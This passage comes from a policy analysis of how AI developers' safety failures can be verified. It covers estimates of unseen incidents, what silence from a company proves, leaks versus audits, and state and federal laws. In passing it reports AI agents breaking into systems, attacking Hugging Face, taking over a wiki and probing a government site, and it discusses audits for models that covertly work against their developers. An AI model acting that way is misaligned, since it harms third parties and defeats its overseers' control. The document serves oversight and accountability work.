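### Is any number defensible?

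There is currently no defensible estimate of the share of safety failures across the industry that remain unseen. Applying the corporate-fraud estimate to the twenty failures in the table would give a total of about 60, or between 44 and 83 using the study's confidence interval. But that interval covers only the statistical uncertainty about accounting misconduct at American companies two decades ago. If the chance of detection were 10%, which is easy to believe for shortened tests and broken staffing promises, the total would be 200.

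The look-back reviews support narrower conclusions. Outsiders knew of none of Anthropic's four break-ins until the company looked for them. If the four were independent, a 50% chance of detection would leave all of them hidden only one time in sixteen, suggesting that the true chance was lower. But all four happened in exercises from the same contractor and involved the same kind of fault, so they are closer to a single case, which would stay hidden half the time at a 50% chance of detection. Some might also have come out later without any review.

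California claims that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times. The claim is untested, but it gives a figure for one company. If it is true and those incidents include all twelve in the table that involve OpenAI's models, the table covers at most 15% of them. This calculation leaves out any incident that OpenAI hasn't noticed.

A developer could estimate much more accurately how many incidents its own searches miss by planting test cases. Suppose it hid 50 realistic transcripts of break-ins among its records, without telling the search team, and the team found 40. That would suggest the search detects about 80% of break-ins of that kind, so if the team also found four real ones, there would probably be about five in all. The estimate's accuracy would depend on how closely the planted cases resembled real ones, so an outside assessor should write them.

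Reading a random sample of transcripts would work less well, because break-ins are so rare. If an assessor read 10,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan did not flag and found no break-in, the true rate would probably be below 3 in 10,000, which still allows for about 140,000 transcripts with break-ins. Neither check would reveal a safety test that managers cancelled or a promise they dropped, because those leave no transcript.

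## Can leaks do the work of verification?

A leak can reveal that managers cancelled a safety test, which no search of transcripts would find. AI developers have hardly any inspectors, and insiders and reporters have in effect been doing that work. Whether leaks can replace inspection depends on what the inspection is meant to establish.

### What verification requires

Verification means checking, independently of a company, whether a claim about it is true, so the claim must be precise enough to be false. Apollo Research, which will assess OpenAI under one of the November agreements, has four such claims to check, according to thezvi: that training did not reward models for working covertly against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Leaks seldom concern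 claims this exact. Even OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power could be read in three ways.

The checker also has to choose what to inspect. If the company chooses, it can show only its best work. Leaks depend on who was unhappy, which files that person could open and whether a reporter took an interest, so nobody can tell how representative the findings are. Drawing records at random avoids both problems, because every record then has a known chance of selection.

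A check that finds nothing means little unless it would probably have found a failure if there had been one. An assessor searching transcripts could measure that probability by planting fake break-ins among the records and counting how many the search finds. For leaks, the equivalent is the chance that a failure would leak, which nobody knows and which differs between companies and between kinds of failure.

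Inspections every six months also limit how long a failure can go unnoticed, whereas leaks follow no timetable. Inspectors report passes as well as failures, but reporters don't publish a story when they find nothing wrong.

| Requirement | Leaks | Apollo's assessment of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that could prove false | Only if the company has made one | Four claims |
| The checker chooses what to inspect | No | Partly: OpenAI provides selected models and data |
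| Known chance of finding a shortfall | No | Not yet, though Apollo will publish its limitations |
| A timetable | No | Four months |
| A published result either way | No | Two reports, with confidential material removed |

Apollo's assessment is far from a full inspection. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded an institute to promote outside audits, and more than 30 co-authors have proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, level 1 roughly matched existing practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access. Level 4 would be reliable enough to support a treaty between countries.

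Leaks are most useful for establishing a single fact, such as the terms of OpenAI's exit papers. But those papers couldn't show whether OpenAI had treated its staff properly in other ways.

### What does silence prove?

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer has a particular shortfall, such as cutting short its safety tests, and nothing comes out for two years. If a shortfall has a 60% chance of becoming public in that time, then of 100 such developers, 50 have the shortfall and 30 of those become known. Of the other 70 developers, 20 have the shortfall, so the silence lowers the probability from 50% to about 29%. If the chance of detection is only 5%, two or three developers become known and about 47 of the remaining 97 have the shortfall, so the probability is still about 49%.

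For a starting probability p and a detection chance d, the general formula is

probability of a shortfall, given silence = p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

It assumes that nobody falsely accuses a developer without the shortfall. The table starts from 50% each time.

| Chance that an existing shortfall would have come out | Probability of a shortfall after silence |
|---|---|
| 90% (a good audit) | 9% |
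| 60% | 29% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 5% | 49% |

OpenAI has many former employees who talk and reporters who know what to ask them, while Alibaba is watched much less closely. Nobody has measured the chance that a shortfall at either company becomes public, but 60% for OpenAI and 5% for Alibaba can serve as illustrative figures. If each company had a 50% chance of falling short on each of twenty matters, each would have ten shortfalls on average. The public would learn of about six at OpenAI and probably one or none at Alibaba, so Alibaba's record would look almost clean even though the two companies were equally bad. OpenAI would have hidden shortfalls on about four of the fourteen matters on which nothing had come out, and Alibaba on nine or ten of nineteen or twenty.

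In practice, six known failures would also reasonably make people more suspicious of OpenAI on the other fourteen, since the same managers probably made many of the decisions. But a reader who raised their estimate of OpenAI's failures would be wrong to leave their estimate of Alibaba's at zero.

The chance that a failure becomes public also depends on the kind of failure. Even at a closely watched developer such as OpenAI, the lack of news about stolen model weights is weak evidence that nobody has taken them. The lack of reports that Alibaba's agents have attacked American companies is stronger evidence that they haven't, because the victims would be free to speak.

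Longer silence is stronger evidence that there was no failure, provided that people stay as willing to talk. After four quiet years instead of two, the probability of a hidden failure falls to 14% for the developer with a 60% chance of detection over two years, but only to 47% for the one with a 5% chance. Silence is weaker evidence if a company frightens its staff. If the October dismissals halved OpenAI's detection chance for failures that only employees can see, from 60% to 30%, the probability after two quiet years would be 41% instead of 29%. Fewer leaks from OpenAI in 2027 could therefore mean either that it had improved or that its staff had become less willing to talk.

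For a little-watched developer, the estimated chance of a safety failure depends almost entirely on the starting probability. Mistral has no known failures in the table and got an F in the Future of Life Institute's index. Someone who started at 80% because of that grade would still be at 79% after two years without a reported failure, if a failure had a 5% chance of being detected in that time. Such a company's published policies and test results, though limited, are better evidence about its safety than its lack of scandals.

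### Does openness get punished?

Companies that disclose failures, or whose employees speak up, attract blame that secretive competitors avoid. If this continues, developers may disclose less and hire people who are less likely to speak up.

The clearest example concerns OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it published with each major launch. David Robinson, who led the writing of them, resigned in early October 2026 and said publicly that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi praised Robinson and called recent reports of misbehaving models from OpenAI and Anthropic "good things". He also treated their contents as evidence that both companies had deep problems, and described the system card for OpenAI's Astra model as "screaming that things are horribly wrong". These judgments may be fair, but thezvi would have had much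 less evidence against a company that published a vaguer card, written by someone with fewer scruples.

The penalty can also be legal, since California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own admissions.

A simple model shows which companies have most reason to stay quiet. A company that discloses a failure pays a certain cost in bad publicity. One that hides it pays a larger cost, but only if somebody finds out. Disclosure is the cheaper choice if

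detection chance × cost of being caught > cost of disclosing

If a company has a 60% chance of being caught hiding a failure, disclosing it is in the company's interest as long as being caught would do at least 1.7 times as much harm as disclosing. If the chance is 5%, being caught would have to do 20 times as much harm. Self-interest therefore gives a company little reason to disclose unless it is closely watched. A company can also make hiding failures less risky by lowering the chance of detection, for example by hiring fewer people who are likely to object.

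No published study appears to have measured whether blame makes AI developers more secretive, and the events of 2026 point both ways. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began publishing incident reports on a schedule and Anthropic announced what it had found in its records, but Google kept quiet about its model's break-ins until a newspaper asked. OpenAI and Anthropic were already under close scrutiny, so their openness fits the model, as does Google's silence. But the behavior of three companies over a few months could fit many explanations. OpenAI also became less open in other ways, dismissing three safety researchers that autumn and limiting what outside assessors could see.

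Critics could address the problem by comparing developers on the same practice before blaming the one they know about, and by treating concealment as a second, worse failure. Google's late confirmation attracted less attention than OpenAI's attack, partly because the story was no longer new, so at present a company that delays may do better. Compulsory reporting would work more reliably than restraint by critics, since a company can't lose out by disclosing what all its competitors must disclose.

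OpenAI has moved towards that view. After the Hugging Face incident, it asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past other organisations' security and expose confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called this a surprising reversal, because OpenAI had opposed the state's efforts to regulate AI in 2024. The company may have become more worried about its agents, but it would also benefit if the law made its rivals monitor their models as closely as it now does.

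### The case for leaks

Wiblin argues that society should put much more effort into supporting staff who object, reporters who investigate and experts who explain what companies are doing wrong. He thinks this work has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort put into it. Many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, and executives fear that talented staff will leave if they decide they work for the bad guys. Events are also moving so fast that there may be no time to wait for legislation, which makes immediate public anger useful.

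Leaks have other advantages over audits. A company knows when auditors are coming, what they have asked to see and what it will be allowed to redact, but it gets no such notice of a leak. Insiders can also reveal things that no assessor was shown or thought to ask about, such as another broken promise like the one about computing power.

Leaks have also changed policies, including OpenAI's exit terms and disclosure rules, and one won a concession from Anthropic on a draft bill. In October 2026 Politico published the draft, a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shown privately to a few congressional offices. Critics objected that it would override state safety laws. Within days Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, wrote that Anthropic would revise that part, in a reply quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.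 According to Wiblin, the chief executive conceded that the company could have handled the matter better but blamed poor communication, and the revisions announced so far would not let states halt a dangerous model, the issue Wiblin considers most important.

The argument has limits. Companies can't prepare for a particular leak, but they can guard against leaks in general by restricting access to documents and inspecting phones. Leaks can also take a year or more to appear. Most seriously, Wiblin's mechanism depends on employees who care about safety and could easily find work elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic have many such employees. xAI had two or three people in its safety organisation, and employees of Chinese developers can rarely criticise their employers through a newspaper. Public pressure therefore works best on companies whose inner workings outsiders can already see.

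Leaks and formal rules can make each other more effective. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their published safety frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A leaked email that contradicts a developer's claim that it follows its framework could be evidence in a lawsuit as well as a news story.

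### What could cover the gaps?

Several new arrangements could reach failures that leaks miss. A dash marks something that public accounts leave open.

| Arrangement | Start | What it could reach | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Serious incidents with no outside witness; risks of internal use | State officials; the public gets anonymised totals from 2027 |
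| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same, with faster reports | State officials |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law in force from the start of 2027 | Whether developers comply with their safety duties | — |
| Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI | Autumn 2026 | Behaviour of unreleased models, monitoring | The company; the public sees some findings, redacted |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Whether a company's controls work | A committee of the company's board |
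| China's cybersecurity reporting rules | 2025 | Serious incidents at Chinese companies | Chinese authorities |
| US–China incident channel | Agreed September 2026 | Incidents that one government tells the other about | The two governments |

The public would see little of this directly. Officials would know more, which is useful because they can investigate and sue. But they would mostly learn what developers chose to report, and reportable incidents are narrowly defined.

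Apart from some cases of models deceiving their developers, SB 53 requires a report only when people have died or been injured, or when a single incident has done over $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called this gap a mistake.

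If an agent takes over an unused wiki or probes a government website, the developer may likewise have no duty to report it. Near misses give the most warning and do the least harm, but the law mostly doesn't cover them. On 18 November, California published recommendations for stronger safety legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

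Under the section of SB 53 that Counsel Stack reproduces, both developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. It may pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security.

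New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Its definitions are nearly the same as California's, and its thresholds for computing power and revenue are identical, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The faster deadline won't help with incidents that fall outside those definitions. The reports are also exempt from the state's public-records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

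The New York law may be most useful for developers that the press neglects. It covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, and a company's headquarters alone doesn't determine whether the law applies, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In principle that includes a large Chinese developer whose model runs there, though a state would struggle to enforce the law against one. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027 and, under current guidance, send summaries of their internal-use risks every quarter. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state is also setting up a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help officials review safety frameworks. Officials who receive a framework from every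 large developer can at least compare them, which a reporter can't do with one company's leaked files.

Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Officials could then notice patterns that no single office would see, but the public would still not see the reports.

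Illinois's law adds independent audits of compliance. These come closest to replacing what insiders have had to do, because an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised. If a developer had written the 20% computing pledge into its safety framework, an auditor could have asked for the figures. The audits' value will depend on who chooses the auditor, who reads the findings and how far developers narrow their frameworks to make compliance easier.

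The White House accord asks for audits too, but it isn't law. President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control. Companies monitor their own models and keep them from hacking into other systems, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports.

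The third layer would be valuable if it were specified. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method and leaves standards to regular meetings of the companies. So each company can choose its own assessor and the claim to be assessed. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the resulting uncertainty over who audits the auditors a giant loophole. Her firm sells accredited audits of this kind and would gain from a stricter rule, but the question is still a good one.

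OpenAI says its November agreements with outside assessors fulfil the accord. thezvi thinks that is plausibly true, which shows how little the accord demands. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour and asked to analyse internal incidents such as the one at Hugging Face, but its part covers a single large training run. Transluce gets six weeks, and a second assessment of about eight weeks is planned for early 2027. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers dismissed in October, recalls watching auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them employee-like access. Balesni asked colleagues why the talks were happening at all.

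These assessments can still provide evidence of good behaviour, which leaks can't. If Apollo finds that OpenAI's models have not tried to work against the company in internal use, Apollo will publish that. A favourable result from a competent assessor is better evidence than a year without leaks. But the agreements are voluntary, and developers with the least evidence of safety to show have the least reason to sign one.

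The Chinese reporting rules and the US–China channel would inform only governments, and each government would have reasons not to embarrass its own companies.

### Will federal law override the states?

State laws provide most of the binding duties in the table. Congress could override, or preempt, those laws, but it has not yet done so for AI safety. The main attempts so far have been an executive order in December 2025, a White House framework in March 2026 and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement in July 2026, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

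Federal rules could verify more than the state laws do. In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would have required licensed independent auditors to check large developers every six months, with full access to their records, staff and systems. Companies that failed to comply could have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that in exchange the draft would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. The audits would also have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them.

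In July the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, the duties that reveal failures without a leak.

Anthropic's draft bill took a similar approach. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer, and the developer could pay them directly if the fee didn't depend on the result, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. An evaluator who found an imminent danger of the most serious kinds would have 72 hours to tell the department. In return, the bill would override state rules on the same subjects as the FRONTIER Act. States would keep their child protection, whistleblower and ordinary liability laws.

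Cimino defended the principle, writing that Congress should override state safety law only with a very strong federal standard, that any override should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and that some members of Congress won't support a bill that leaves regulation entirely unconstrained. He promised to make clearer that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. Critics replied that the draft's standard wasn't strong. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to US Congress* also contrasted the draft with Anthropic's statement in June that states should keep full authority unless a strong federal law existed.

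Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, judged Anthropic's leaked draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, because it gave officials almost no power to write detailed rules and less power to shut down a model in an emergency. He thought some caution about these powers might make sense to anyone who feared a president would use them against a company he disliked. He preferred Anthropic's version on audits because it had better provisions on access to information and employed auditors continuously, as thezvi quotes him in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

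November's elections changed the likely bargain, because Democrats, who have mostly resisted weakening state safeguards, will control both chambers from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a rewritten FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

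A federal floor would probably protect New York's 72-hour deadline and Illinois's audits, but where federal and state rules differed, someone would have to decide which protects people more. If a federal law required quarterly audits that only officials could read, and a state required yearly audits that anyone could read, each would be stronger in one respect. Industry groups still want one national standard. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, told a panel in Washington on 1 December that even a three-year freeze on state laws would be "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He intends to reintroduce his bill, which would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems.
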